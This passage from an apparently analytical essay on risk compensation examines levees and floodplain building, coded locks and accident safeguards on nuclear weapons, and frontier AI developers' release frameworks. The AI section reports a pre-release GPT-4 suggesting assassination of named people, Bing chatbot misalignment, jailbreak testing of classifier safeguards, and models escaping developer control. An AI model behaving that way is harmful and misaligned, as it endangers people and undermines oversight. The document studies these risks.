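In the last row, expected damage is 25% higher than before the levee because floods come a quarter as often but each destroys five times as much. Residents could easily miss the increase, since floods come only once a century on average.

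The table assumes that nobody would have built anything new without the levee. If property would have doubled anyway, expected damage without the levee would have reached $8 million a year, and the levee alone would have cut that to $2 million. With actual damage of $5 million, the offset share is then 50 percent instead of 133 percent. Town growth can therefore make a levee look harmful when it has prevented a lot of damage, just as growing coal output made the safety lamp look harmful.

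### Comparing protected and unprotected land

Georgic and Klaiber (2022) give the clearest estimate of extra building in *A Flood of Construction*. They compared areas that gained a levee with areas that had none and found that new levees raised the rate of home building by more than 50 percent. The effect lasted for decades but weakened over time.

A 50 percent rise in the rate of building is much less than a fivefold increase in property. Suppose an area has 100 houses and would gain another 100 without a levee, but gains 150 with one, so it ends up with 250 houses instead of 200. If the levee cuts the chance of a flood by three quarters, the extra houses offset about 8 percent of its benefit. Even if the land had started empty, they would offset only 17 percent. Extra building would cancel the whole benefit only if the area ended up with four times as much property as it would have had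 without the levee. This calculation leaves out any extra damage from deeper water or from houses built without raised floors.

Ouazad and Kahn found that the effect of levees on development depended on which neighborhoods they compared. They followed 13,567 neighborhoods in 59 metropolitan areas from 1940 to 2010. Near the boundary of the protected land, neighborhoods inside became denser relative to those outside. Across whole counties, the estimated effect of protection on population and housing was positive in the first four decades after the 1936 Flood Control Act, but negative by 2000 and 2010. House prices rose in both comparisons.

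Comparing construction just inside and just outside the protected area can exaggerate the levee's effect. If a builder moves a planned house from just outside the area to just inside it, the difference between the two sides grows by two houses, although the total number of houses in the town stays the same. The comparisons between Army battalions could mislead in the same way.

*Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains* (Ding, Lin and colleagues, 2023) is a national study of thousands of levees, based on about 70 years of land-cover data. After construction, urban growth sped up more behind the levees than in the surrounding counties, though in some counties it slowed. Later laws and regulations appear to have gradually reversed the effect.

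Other recent evidence suggests that Americans have become more cautious about floodplains. Route Fifty's *The US is finally curbing floodplain development, new research shows* (2024) reports that developers have built less on floodplains since 2000 than the appeal of living near water would suggest. In *The safe development paradox of the United States regulatory floodplain*, Sanchez, Lawrimore and colleagues (2024) found that across 2,330 counties, developed land inside the 100-year floodplain grew by 13 percent from 2001 to 2019, compared with 17 to 20 percent outside it.

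Sanchez and colleagues are more worried about the land just outside the line, where the rules don't apply but floods can still occur. A 250-meter-wide strip there contains 24 percent of the developed land in their study. They take this as a sign that the line encourages building next to it. But developed land grew at about the same rate in every zone outside the line, including those more than two kilometers away. Many towns grew up beside rivers long before FEMA drew its maps, which could explain the concentration without any response to the rules.

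On China's coast, urban land in flood-prone areas grew faster where flood protection was weak, the reverse of a simple levee effect. *Does flood protection affect urban expansion in the coastal flood-prone area* reports that this land grew by 6.5 percent a year overall between 2000 and 2020, but by 9.4 percent a year in counties with weak protection. Fast-growing counties may not have built their defenses yet, so the difference doesn't show that protection discourages building.

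### Deaths along the Jamuna River

Few studies examine whether people behind levees are more likely to die in a flood. *The interplay between structural flood protection, population density, and flood mortality* (Ferdous, Di Baldassarre and colleagues, 2020) does so in Bangladesh, where the government built a levee along only one bank of the Jamuna in the 1960s. In one pair of districts, the protected side has 1,730 people per square kilometer and the unprotected side has 1,100. The population on the protected side has also been growing about twice as fast.

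In 2017 the river reached a record height and flooded similar shares of both banks. In the rural areas, 3 people per 100,000 died on the protected side and 1 per 100,000 on the other. In the towns, 2 per 100,000 died where protection was stronger and 1 per 100,000 where it was weaker. Ferdous and colleagues suggest that people behind the levee had become complacent and prepared less.

Given the populations of the four areas, these rates amount to roughly eight or nine deaths, too few to support much of a conclusion. A single capsized boat could have reversed the result. The study also compares the areas only in a severe flood. The protected areas had less damage from ordinary floods and more economic growth, and a full account of the levee would have to include both.

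### Building as the purpose of a levee

Governments often build levees so that people can use the land. Bea-Taylor argues in *Flood control and metropolitan development in Houston, Miami and Tampa, 1935-1985* that all three cities depended on federal flood control to grow into major regional centers. As with aviation, the added exposure brought benefits that the offset share does not measure.

In the invented example, the fivefold growth puts another $400 million of property at risk and adds $4 million a year to expected damage, or 1 percent of the new property's value. Building there is worthwhile if the benefit to people of living on the floodplain instead of higher ground is worth more than 1 percent of the property's value a year. Before the levee, the threshold was 4 percent. If the benefit is worth 2 percent, a sensible town would build on the floodplain only after the levee went up,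 and its expected flood damage would rise.

This argument assumes that the people who gain also bear the losses, and it counts only property. A town might reasonably reject a 1 in 100 chance of a flood that drowns hundreds of people, even if the land is valuable.

Levees help some people at the expense of others. Bradt and Aldy (2025), in *Private Benefits from Public Investment in Climate Adaptation and Resilience*, estimate that a levee raises the value of the homes it protects by 3 to 4 percent but lowers the value of nearby homes by 1 to 5 percent because it pushes water toward them. In an earlier version of the work that Aldy (2023) presented, the gains to homeowners did not exceed the cost of building the levees. That comparison leaves out any benefit to farms and businesses.

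The geologist Nicholas Pinter and colleagues found a similar mix of benefit and harm along the Mississippi. UC Davis reports that, in their models, the Sny Island levee system prevents about $51 million of flood damage a year, mostly to farming, but adds up to 8 feet of water at the town of Hannibal, Missouri. Up to a third of the houses behind the levees are at greater risk than they would be without the levees, because a levee failure is so destructive. That extra danger would exist even if nobody had built a house in response to the levees.

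Pinter is more critical of the levees around Natomas, a neighborhood of Sacramento. In CapRadio's *Scientists Say Levees Can Increase Flood Risk And Long Term Damage* (2016), he says that the project "was built for the purpose of encouraging construction" and that developers collected the profits. If so, the extra building was part of the plan, and a forecast of the levees' benefits should have accounted for the added flood exposure.

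### Government choices and private choices

Federal officials decide whether to build or help pay for a levee and which rules apply behind it. Local officials decide whether to permit building there. Developers then decide whether to build, and households decide whether to move in and whether to buy insurance. A government takes more risk in response to its own safety measure when it lifts a rule or approves a housing development because a levee has made the land safer. If building was always allowed on the land but developers build only after the levee is in place, the extra risk is a private response that the government failed to prevent.

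Most of the studies count houses, so they can't separate government decisions from private ones, because a new house behind a levee usually needs both a permit and a buyer. Vinnakota and Ziff's result on insurance is a clearer case of private response, since households dropped their policies before FEMA changed anything. The release from building rules is clearly a government response, because households can't exempt themselves.

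Governments also permit building on land that has recently flooded. In 1993, floods in the Midwest broke or overtopped more than 1,000 levees and killed 50 people, and officials paid to move some communities to higher ground. By 2008, Missouri had authorized more than $2 billion of new development in areas that had been under water, according to Route Fifty's *As Flood Risks Increase, It's Time to Recognize the Limits of Levees* (2019). This could be a response to repaired or stronger levees, but caution could equally have faded, as researchers found in coal mines and drug companies.

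Sometimes building on a floodplain leads the government to build a levee. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott pointed out in 1977 that people will build on a floodplain if they expect the government to protect them afterward. The government might prefer an empty floodplain, but once the houses are there, a levee becomes the sensible choice. This is moral hazard, since the builders take a risk that they expect taxpayers to remove. Levees built in response to development also make the evidence harder to interpret, since a neighborhood may get a levee because it was already growing and then simply keep growing.

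Ouazad and Kahn simulated this problem with a model based partly on St. Louis. A government that could commit to a long-term plan built levees and then let them gradually wear out, because promising to maintain them would draw more people to the river. A government that could not commit built a much larger system, and three to four times as many people moved onto the floodplain.

Federal officials can weaken the all-or-nothing rule without abandoning levees. In 2021 FEMA began pricing flood insurance to better reflect the risk that remains behind a levee. Officials could also require raised floors in new houses behind accredited levees, as they already do on the rest of the 100-year floodplain. Builders could still use the land and shallow floods would do less damage, but each house would cost more. Ostriker and Russo estimate that raising a house in Florida adds 25 percent to the cost of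 building it.

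## Nuclear weapons and devices against accidental or unauthorized use

The United States deployed nuclear weapons in Europe years before it added locks to prevent their unauthorized use, whereas levees were usually built before most of the houses behind them. The initial deployment therefore wasn't a response to the safety the locks provided, though a government may take more risk once it has such a device.

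### Always and never

Armed forces want a nuclear weapon to work whenever the country's leader orders its use and never to explode otherwise, but these demands conflict. A bomb stored in pieces in a guarded vault is very unlikely to go off by accident, but an enemy could destroy it before anyone assembles it. A bomb on an aircraft beside a runway is ready within minutes, but the aircraft can catch fire or its crew can disobey orders. The US Department of Defense's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978) calls quick reaction "not by any means compatible" with protection against accidental detonation or launch.

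A safety device reduces the conflict between safety and readiness, which gives commanders a reason to use up the added margin, for example by putting more aircraft on alert. Inspectors check readiness constantly, and deterrence depends on it every day. No accident with a nuclear weapon has ever caused a nuclear explosion, so making a force safer when it already seems safe brings little visible benefit.

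Junior officers felt the same pressure. *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, by Sagan and Waltz, reports that during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, officers at a base in Montana rigged their missiles so that they could launch them on their own. This broke the safety rules, and someone later altered the evidence to hide this from higher authorities.

### How the first locks worked

A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters the right code. American officials wanted such locks mainly because of the weapons they had assigned to allied forces in Europe. American custodians were supposed to control these weapons until the president released them, but they sometimes had little control. Some missiles needed two keys to launch, one held by an American and the other by an allied officer.

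President John F. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, described the available locks in a memo attached to the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962). Most bombs and longer-range missiles would get an electromechanical lock inside the weapon. Some older bombs would get a combination lock over the socket for the arming plug, which the bomb needed to work. For short-range missiles and artillery shells, custodians would keep the plugs in safes that could destroy their contents.

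Wiesner thought the locks would probably be decisive against a deranged individual and would deter troops from firing without orders in a crisis. A group that seized a weapon might still get it to work, and the locks did not prevent a crash or fire from setting off a bomb.

Wiesner noted that the locks did not have to make the weapons any slower to use, because any level of command could hold the code, even the American custodian with the unit in the field. In an emergency, a president could therefore give up the whole safety gain by sending out the codes.

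The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, had seen no need for such devices. In a 1961 paper, they found the existing arrangements satisfactory, according to OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence*, which reprints notes on declassified records. The paper gave John Pender, a State Department lawyer, the impression that units in the field would use their weapons when they saw fit, without waiting for the president.

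### Which came first in Europe

The United States began placing nuclear weapons in Western Europe in 1954, and in December 1957 the NATO allies agreed to set up stockpiles there. When Kennedy took office in January 1961, allied forces had about 500 American warheads assigned to them, none with coded locks. So the original decision to spread the weapons around Europe can't have been a response to the locks.

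Kennedy's next decisions look more like compensation. He stopped assigning more warheads to allied forces while officials studied how to control them, but let shipments to American forces continue. According to the National Security Archive, the halt lasted until plans to install locks were under way. In April 1962 he approved about 1,000 more warheads for the allies and ordered urgent work on the locks.

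A State Department record of a meeting with members of Congress the next month, *White House Briefing For Joint Committee On Atomic Energy* (1962), gives the officials' reasons. Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defense secretary, said the Pentagon had decided to resume after studying the problem and taking steps to protect the weapons better. If the decision depended on those steps, safety measures led the government to accept more exposure. But Gilpatric put much more weight on promises to the allies. The United States had already sold them aircraft and missiles designed for nuclear warheads, which he conceded was "putting the cart before the horse". Senator Henry Jackson objected that the government was really spreading nuclear weapons to more countries.

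Gilpatric also told the meeting that the warheads would be deployed before the locks were ready. The plan would raise the number of warheads assigned to allied forces from about 500 to about 1,580. If each warhead was equally likely to be misused, total risk would more than triple until the locks were installed. The locks would then have to prevent about two thirds of the misuse to bring total risk back to its old level.

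In June 1962 Kennedy ordered locks for all the weapons assigned to NATO commands, including those of American forces. Wiesner expected the work to cost about $23 million and finish in August 1964. In April Kennedy had, among other conditions, barred aircraft on quick-reaction alert from carrying two-stage weapons, which include hydrogen bombs. On October 25, during the Cuban missile crisis, he canceled part of the April order and allowed NATO's alert aircraft to load more kinds of weapon. The locks on their bombs were not due until 1963, so the crisis explains his decision better than the locks do.

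The number of weapons kept growing. A Pentagon plan from early 1964 included nearly three times as many weapons for allied forces as the president had authorized two years earlier. Macmillan's *The Arms Race and the Nuclear Brink*, a textbook chapter, says that Kennedy raised the total in Europe from 2,500 to 7,200. The locks may have made this growth easier to accept, but military planners had wanted it before the locks existed. In March 1961 Gilpatric had told the White House that, under existing plans, the country's need for nuclear weapons would double by 1969.

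### Bomb design and airborne alert

Protecting a bomb against accidents requires different engineering from protecting it against unauthorized use. In many early weapons, the crew kept the capsule of plutonium or uranium separate and inserted it only when they expected to use the bomb. Without the capsule, a crash could set off the conventional explosives but not cause a nuclear explosion. In the late 1950s the United States moved to sealed weapons with the nuclear material permanently inside, which were quicker to use and easier to maintain.

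Designers tried to make the sealed weapons "one-point safe", meaning that if the conventional explosive went off at any single point, as it might in a crash, the chance of a significant nuclear explosion would be at most one in a million. This is the best candidate for a safety gain that came before a riskier practice, because the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the Air Force's long-range bombers, could hardly have kept complete weapons in the air every day without it. However, one-point safety partly replaced the protection of keeping the capsule in a separate container, which the military had just given up. A bomb kept that way was safer than any sealed bomb, one-point safe or not, so there was no clear gain to offset compared with the early 1950s.

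By 1961 the US Strategic Air Command was routinely flying B-52 bombers with hydrogen bombs on board, a practice called airborne alert, so that a surprise attack could not destroy the whole force on the ground. On January 17, 1966, one of the bombers collided with a tanker over Palomares in Spain. On January 21, 1968, another crashed near the American base at Thule in Greenland. In both accidents conventional explosives in the bombs went off and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion.

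The bomber that crashed about seven miles from the base at Thule was itself a safeguard. SAC kept an aircraft above the base's early-warning radar so that, if the radar went silent, the crew could report whether the Soviet Union had attacked it. Sagan points out that nobody in charge had imagined that the bomber might crash and its bombs explode, which would have looked like the kind of attack the crew was there to report.

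Civilian leaders ended airborne alert in 1968 because of the crashes, though long-range missiles had already made the flights less necessary. The Strategic Air Command still planned to send armed bombers over Thule in future crises. The Pentagon also set a stricter standard that year, requiring the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion to be below one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and below one in a million in an accident such as a fire.

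Engineers later met this standard with "strong links" and "weak links". A strong link is a switch that keeps electricity from the detonators unless it receives a particular pattern of signals. A weak link is a part the bomb cannot explode without. It is designed to fail in a fire before the strong link does, so a burning bomb should be disabled before electricity can reach the detonators. The first American bomb with the full system entered service in 1977, nine years after airborne alert ended.

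| Date | Deployment and alert | Safety measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1954–57 | Weapons go to Europe; NATO agrees to stockpiles | Many weapons have separate capsules |
| Late 1950s to 1961 | Airborne alert begins and becomes routine | Sealed weapons, designed to be one-point safe, replace separate capsules |
| 1962 | Kennedy approves 1,000 more warheads for allied forces | Kennedy orders coded locks |
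| 1968 | Airborne alert ends | Pentagon sets a stricter standard for accidents |
| 1976–77 | Weapons remain in Europe | President Ford's deployment plan requires locks in NATO Europe; first bomb with the full strong-link and weak-link system |

In most of these cases the military adopted the risky practice first, and accidents or political alarm then led to the safety measure. The main exception is April 1962, and even then Kennedy released the warheads because locks were coming, not because they had already made the weapons safer. The locks also spread slowly beyond Europe. In August 1963 officials put off deciding whether to fit them to Minuteman, the newest US long-range missile, until they had a feasibility study, according to the summary of the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963).

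### Whether to help new nuclear states

Countries that built nuclear weapons later could in principle receive safety devices before they chose how to deploy their weapons. It would then be easier to recognize whether they took more risk because they had the devices. Other governments have to consider that possibility before they offer help.

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz was not very worried about accidents in new nuclear states. In his exchange with Scott Sagan, he argued that every nuclear state had begun with crude weapons and kept control of them, and that new ones would take good care of theirs because "they have every incentive to do so". Sagan answered that military organizations do not reliably act in the national interest. He also expected new nuclear states to have more trouble than the superpowers did, because some could not afford good safety devices, their secret programs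 would escape outside criticism, and rivals who shared a border would have only minutes to judge whether a warning was real.

Sagan therefore favored sharing some knowledge, such as how to secure storage sites, design safer weapons and screen personnel, as long as it did not make the weapons more ready for use. But he warned that a broad program could be "highly counterproductive" if it convinced new nuclear states that they could safely keep large arsenals on high alert. He wanted them to keep a few weapons, unassembled and stored away from the missiles and aircraft, under civilian control.

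Sagan's warning does not depend on his view that organizations behave irrationally. Like the company in Trammell's model, a government that weighs the consequences as carefully as Waltz supposed might assemble its bombs once a device made doing so less dangerous. Coded locks could have an especially strong effect on leaders who fear a coup, because those leaders might give locked bombs to officers they wouldn't trust with unlocked ones.

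Supporters of assistance reply that leaving the weapons unprotected is reckless because theft or an accident could kill so many people. The disagreement depends largely on how many weapons the state would put on alert with and without help. Suppose the state has 40 weapons, all in storage, and a weapon on alert is ten times as likely to have a serious accident as a stored one. Suppose also that safety devices cut the risk by 80 percent, whether a weapon is stored or on alert.

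| | Total risk (one stored weapon without devices = 1) | Offset share |
|---|---|---|
| No devices, all 40 in storage | 40 | – |
| Devices, all 40 in storage | 8 | 0% |
| Devices, 10 on alert | 26 | 56% |
| Devices, all 40 on alert | 80 | 225% |

In this example, the devices reduce total risk if the state responds by putting up to 17 weapons on alert. With 18 or more on alert, the risk is higher than before. But if the state would have put all 40 on alert anyway, perhaps during a war scare, total risk without the devices would have been 400. The last row would then be an 80 percent reduction with no offset. Opponents of assistance tend to compare the last row with the risk in a quiet year, while supporters tend to compare it with the risk in a crisis.

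Withholding help also has risks. Feaver and Niou (1996), in *Managing Nuclear Proliferation*, point out that international rules against the spread of nuclear weapons deny countries critical materials, so those that build a bomb anyway are more likely to have an unsafe arsenal. They compare upholding the rules with attacking the new nuclear state or assisting it. Assistance could encourage other countries to build bombs if they expect help afterward. That would be moral hazard rather than risk compensation, and it could happen even if every country that received help kept its weapons in storage.

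Rivals have another reason to hesitate, because an engineer who explains how to make a bomb safer may also reveal how to build a better one. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding examines such exchanges in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024). One government can explain the basic idea of a coded lock to another in conversation, but more complex devices depend on practical knowledge that experts can share only by working together, so Ding stresses trust between the two countries' technical experts. The United States discussed coded locks with the Soviet Union during the Cold War. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) cites this as a precedent for helping China make its AI safer, but warns that technical help could also advance Chinese capabilities. It suggests that cooperation on risk management or incident reporting may be safer.

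### What is known about Pakistan

Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and after the attacks of September 11, 2001, American officials feared that extremists might get hold of one. The New York Times reported in 2007 that the United States had secretly spent almost $100 million helping Pakistan guard its arsenal. The money paid for items such as helicopters, night-vision goggles, fences and a training center. The Bush administration also considered sharing coded locks but decided that the law did not allow it. Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, thought this was a mistake and that every country with the bomb should get the locks. Pakistani officials worried that American devices might contain a hidden switch for disabling their weapons, and said they had developed their own locks.

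No Pakistani weapon is known to have exploded by accident or fallen into the wrong hands. Pakistan's arsenal has grown from a few dozen warheads in 2001 to about 170, by outside estimates. In 2011 Pakistan tested the Nasr, a missile with a range of about 60 kilometers. Because the Nasr is useful only near the front line, commanders would probably want to disperse it early in a war. Opponents of assistance had feared this kind of change.

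But there is little reason to blame American help. Pakistani officials presented the Nasr as an answer to Indian plans for a rapid, limited invasion, and Pakistan was already producing material for more bombs before the help began. Fences and helicopters also do less than a coded lock to make it safe to give a field commander an assembled weapon.

Secrecy prevents a better test. Outsiders do not know how Pakistan's locks work, how many weapons have them, or when engineers installed them. They also do not know how often the army assembles its weapons or moves them out of storage. Without this information, they cannot show that Pakistan changed how it handled its weapons after making them safer. American officials who know more have reason to keep quiet, since public discussion of the program could embarrass Pakistan's government and help anyone planning a theft.

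Assistance could also add danger without making anyone feel safer. In 2009 the journalist Seymour Hersh suggested that Pakistan might hide some of its weapons from the United States. Geoff Forden (2009), in a post on Sagan's redundancy problem, doubted much of Hersh's account but considered the dangers if it were true. Guards at a secret depot would not recognize the technicians sent to assemble the weapons, so an impostor could get in more easily. If Pakistan had agreed to let American teams remove weapons in an emergency, terrorists might pose as one of those teams. Forden thought the United States should offer money for physical security and advice on other dangers, but not handle the weapons directly.

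## Frontier AI developers

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, build the most capable AI models of their time. Several publish the rules they use to decide when a model is safe enough to release. If better safety methods make such a company willing to take more risk, it could train a more capable model, give more people access to it, or spend less time testing it.

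Frontier AI developers have released steadily more capable models while improving their safety methods. That doesn't show that the safety methods led to the releases, because the companies were also buying more computing power and finding better ways to train models. Evidence of risk compensation would have to show that a company held something back because it was dangerous, then released it because a safety measure had reduced the danger.

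### Training on human feedback

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare or rate a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer, which makes it more reliable. In *Notes on risk compensation*, Trammell suggests that this added reliability may have made some companies comfortable releasing more capable, and perhaps more dangerous, models than they otherwise would have.

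Releasing a model after feedback training counts as risk compensation only if the company already had something worth selling and was keeping it back because it was dangerous. Feedback training can also improve the product itself. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) points out that a model that does what its developer intends is also more useful. A company that releases a chatbot because feedback training turned it into a good product is responding to that improvement rather than to a safety gain.

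OpenAI's training of GPT-4, which it released in 2023, partly separates the two effects. According to Guest and colleagues, OpenAI first used human feedback to make the model as helpful as possible, and then used a second round to make it less harmful. Between these rounds, a tester found that the model tried to satisfy every request. When he posed as an anti-AI radical, it suggested assassinating leaders in AI and named them. OpenAI already had a useful model, but nobody suggests that it meant to release the model in that state. If OpenAI would not have released GPT-4 without the second round, a safety measure made the release possible.

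However, nobody knows what OpenAI would have done if feedback training had never existed. It might have released a weaker model, or the same model with crude filters. It also had commercial reasons not to sell a model that recommends murder.

Microsoft's launch of its Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, the same year is evidence against the claim. Guest and colleagues think Microsoft could have used feedback training to make the chatbot less blatantly misaligned (less prone to behave in ways its developer did not intend). Microsoft launched it despite this misalignment, so safety concerns were evidently not holding the release back. Better training would therefore have made the chatbot safer, with nothing to offset the gain.

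They add that Microsoft's failure may have been good for the world because it caused little harm and alerted many people to the problem. A well-behaved chatbot might have convinced those people that later, more powerful systems would be just as easy to control. Such a false sense of security about future models can lead to extra risk even when a safety method works perfectly on the current one.

Feedback training probably helped companies release models to the general public, but there is no good evidence of how much more capable those models were than the ones the companies would have released without it.

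### The dangerous valley

Guest and colleagues give the most direct argument that AI safety work could increase risk, which they describe as risk compensation. If a model is very unsafe, even a selfish company won't release it, because a catastrophe would hurt the company too. If the model is very safe, the company releases it and little goes wrong. A model in the "dangerous valley" between these is safe enough for the company to profit from releasing it but too dangerous for everyone else.

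Suppose a company would earn $10 billion by releasing a model and lose $20 billion in a catastrophe. Society as a whole, including the company, would gain $30 billion from the release and lose $1,000 billion in a catastrophe.

| Chance of catastrophe if released | Company's expected gain | Society's expected gain | Does the company release it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −$2 billion | −$570 billion | No |
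| 40% | +$2 billion | −$370 billion | Yes |
| 10% | +$8 billion | −$70 billion | Yes |
| 2% | +$9.6 billion | +$10 billion | Yes |

The company releases the model once the chance of catastrophe falls below 50 percent, but society benefits from the release only if the chance is below 3 percent. Safety work that cuts the chance from 60 to 40 percent therefore does great harm, because it leads the company to release a model it would otherwise have kept in the laboratory. Cutting the chance from 40 to 10 percent does a lot of good, because the company would have released the model either way. Whether safety work is harmful depends on whether it changes the company's decision.

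Researchers can't calculate the offset share for the step from 60 to 40 percent. If the company had kept withholding the model, there would have been no harm from release with or without the safety work, so the expected fall in harm is zero and the formula divides by zero. For withheld models, researchers would have to report the added risk directly.

The company in Trammell's model can raise the risk even if it bears the whole loss, but the valley exists because outsiders bear most of the loss. Guest and colleagues therefore suggest licenses that would let a regulator block a release, and an agreement under which companies share very large profits, so that they gain less from a gamble. They also want to limit how many companies could decide alone to release a model, for example by making models harder to steal.

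The argument assumes that the company judges the risk fairly accurately, but a company that underestimates the risk can enter the valley without knowing it. A company can also enter the valley before releasing a model, when it decides whether to start or continue training, because a sufficiently capable model may be dangerous while still in the laboratory. Guest and colleagues still support more work on alignment (making AI systems behave as their developers intend) because they expect that governments and companies can keep these problems under control.

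### Safety frameworks as rules for release

The large developers have voluntary safety frameworks that list dangerous capabilities and the protection each one requires. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) includes the ability to help make biological or chemical weapons among these capabilities. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind's framework, as revised in February 2025, allowed a model's general release once a corporate governance body had judged the case for its safety adequate.

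If a rule lets a company release a model once its safeguards are sufficient, better safeguards will by design lead to wider or earlier release. For example, if a model is finished and the safeguard it needs takes three months to develop instead of a year, the public gets the model nine months sooner. As with a limit on a plant's expected deaths, this can happen without anyone becoming more willing to take risks.

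Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) leaves more to judgment. The company promises to maintain certain protections, such as those against helping someone with an undergraduate science degree make a chemical or biological weapon. Every three to six months, it must also publish a report explaining whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. This is closer to the choice in Trammell's model than to a fixed ceiling. A more useful model can justify more risk, so a safety gain could lead Anthropic to accept a higher total risk.

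Anthropic's Mythos models are the best-documented case of a company widening access because its safeguards had improved. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, only to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure companies. It said it hoped to offer similar abilities to everyone once its safeguards were strong enough. Less than three months later, on June 9, it released Claude Fable 5 to the public (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026).

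Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 had some safeguards lifted and was available only to approved organizations. Separate AI systems called classifiers screened requests to Fable 5 and passed risky ones to an older, weaker model. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets around the safeguards on any topic. However, the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress toward one in a brief trial. Anthropic judged the safeguards "robust enough for a general release".

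Anthropic's announcement beforehand that wider access would depend on safeguards is better evidence of cause than John Buddle's remark about the miner's lamp, because Buddle linked the lamp to a dangerous practice years afterward. It is harder to say what would have happened without the safeguards. Suppose 1,000 members of the public and 2 people at the approved organizations would try to misuse the model, and safeguards stop 99 percent of the public's attempts.

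| Who can use the model | Attempts that get past the safeguards |
|---|---|
| Approved organizations only | 2 |
| Approved organizations, and the public with safeguards | 12 |
| Approved organizations, and the public without safeguards | 1,002 |

The safeguards led to six times as much misuse if Anthropic would otherwise have kept the model restricted, but they prevented almost all misuse if competition would soon have forced it to release the model unprotected. Given Anthropic's statements in April, the restricted model is the more natural comparison, at least for the first few months. The count also leaves out the benefits to millions of legitimate users.

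Anthropic did the same in November 2026. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the public version sends many questions about cybersecurity and biology to weaker models, while security teams can apply to use Claude Mythos 5.2. Mythos 5.2 scored 76 percent on one cybersecurity test, compared with 62 percent for Mythos 5.1, which Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) covered in early September. The public safeguards therefore covered more dangerous abilities than they had two months earlier, so the same failure rate could lead to more harm.

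The safeguards also changed. In June, Fable 5 passed most biology and chemistry questions to Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic later altered the biology safeguards to reduce false alarms, and by November Fable 5.2 was sending flagged biology questions to a newer model, Opus 5. A more accurate classifier can help biologists without helping anyone make a weapon, whereas one that simply blocks less would reduce the safety margin. People outside the company cannot easily tell which kind of change was made.

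Governments can also decide who gets access to a model. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 along with Providing Mythos 5* reports that an American export-control directive suspended all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shortly after the June launch. Access later resumed. A measure of Anthropic's willingness to take risks based on release dates would have to exclude this interruption, because the government imposed it.

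### Changes to thresholds and clauses about rivals

The frameworks have become more permissive in several ways since 2023. Before April 2025, OpenAI said it would not release any model that posed more than a "medium" risk, according to Fortune (2025). In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated the Astra model "Critical" for cybersecurity and described the stronger safeguards the model would need for release. The change is smaller than the labels suggest, because the earlier rule counted the risk that remained after safeguards, while the newer labels describe what a model can do before safeguards. Under both rules, better safeguards could allow OpenAI to release a dangerous model.

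According to The Decoder, OpenAI's 2025 revision also added a clause under which the company may adjust its own requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable protection, provided that the overall level of risk does not rise. That condition is easier to meet for misuse than for loss of control. A criminal who already has a rival's unprotected model gains little from a second one. But if two models each have a 1 percent chance of escaping their developers' control, and the chances are independent, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2 percent.

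Anthropic originally promised to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It dropped that promise in February 2026. An executive cited by Semafor said that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In its current policy, Anthropic argues that if careful companies paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

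Anthropic now makes some of its commitments conditional on what rivals do:

- If it has a clear lead with a model that could automate AI research, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own protections are at least as good.
- If a rival adopts a clearly better protection that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic will try to match it but won't necessarily delay.

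Google DeepMind wrote in its 2025 framework that its adoption of the recommended measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

None of these changes is good evidence of compensation. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it cited its competitors, not better safety methods, and a company might loosen a rule to keep up with rivals even if safety methods had not improved. Anthropic attributed some earlier changes to the difficulty of testing. In 2024, for example, it extended the interval between full assessments from three months to six, saying that frequent testing was crowding out better testing.

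The clauses about rivals can also work against risk compensation. Under Anthropic's second commitment, safety progress at other companies can oblige Anthropic to slow development and catch up on safety, which is the opposite of crowding out. This applies only if every relevant competitor has strong protections.

### How much developers hold back

A reader of *Notes on risk compensation* objected that the theory may not apply to AI, because companies showed little "meaningful restraint". If companies are already going as fast as they can, the reader argued, safety work can't lead them to speed up, so its benefits aren't offset. Trammell agreed that there was not much restraint at the time but thought this could well change.

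By the summer of 2026, unreleased OpenAI models had been involved in a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI had early evidence of Astra's hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs.

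In November, Madison Mills of Axios spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest models. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had already delayed the initial training of one recent model to improve security.

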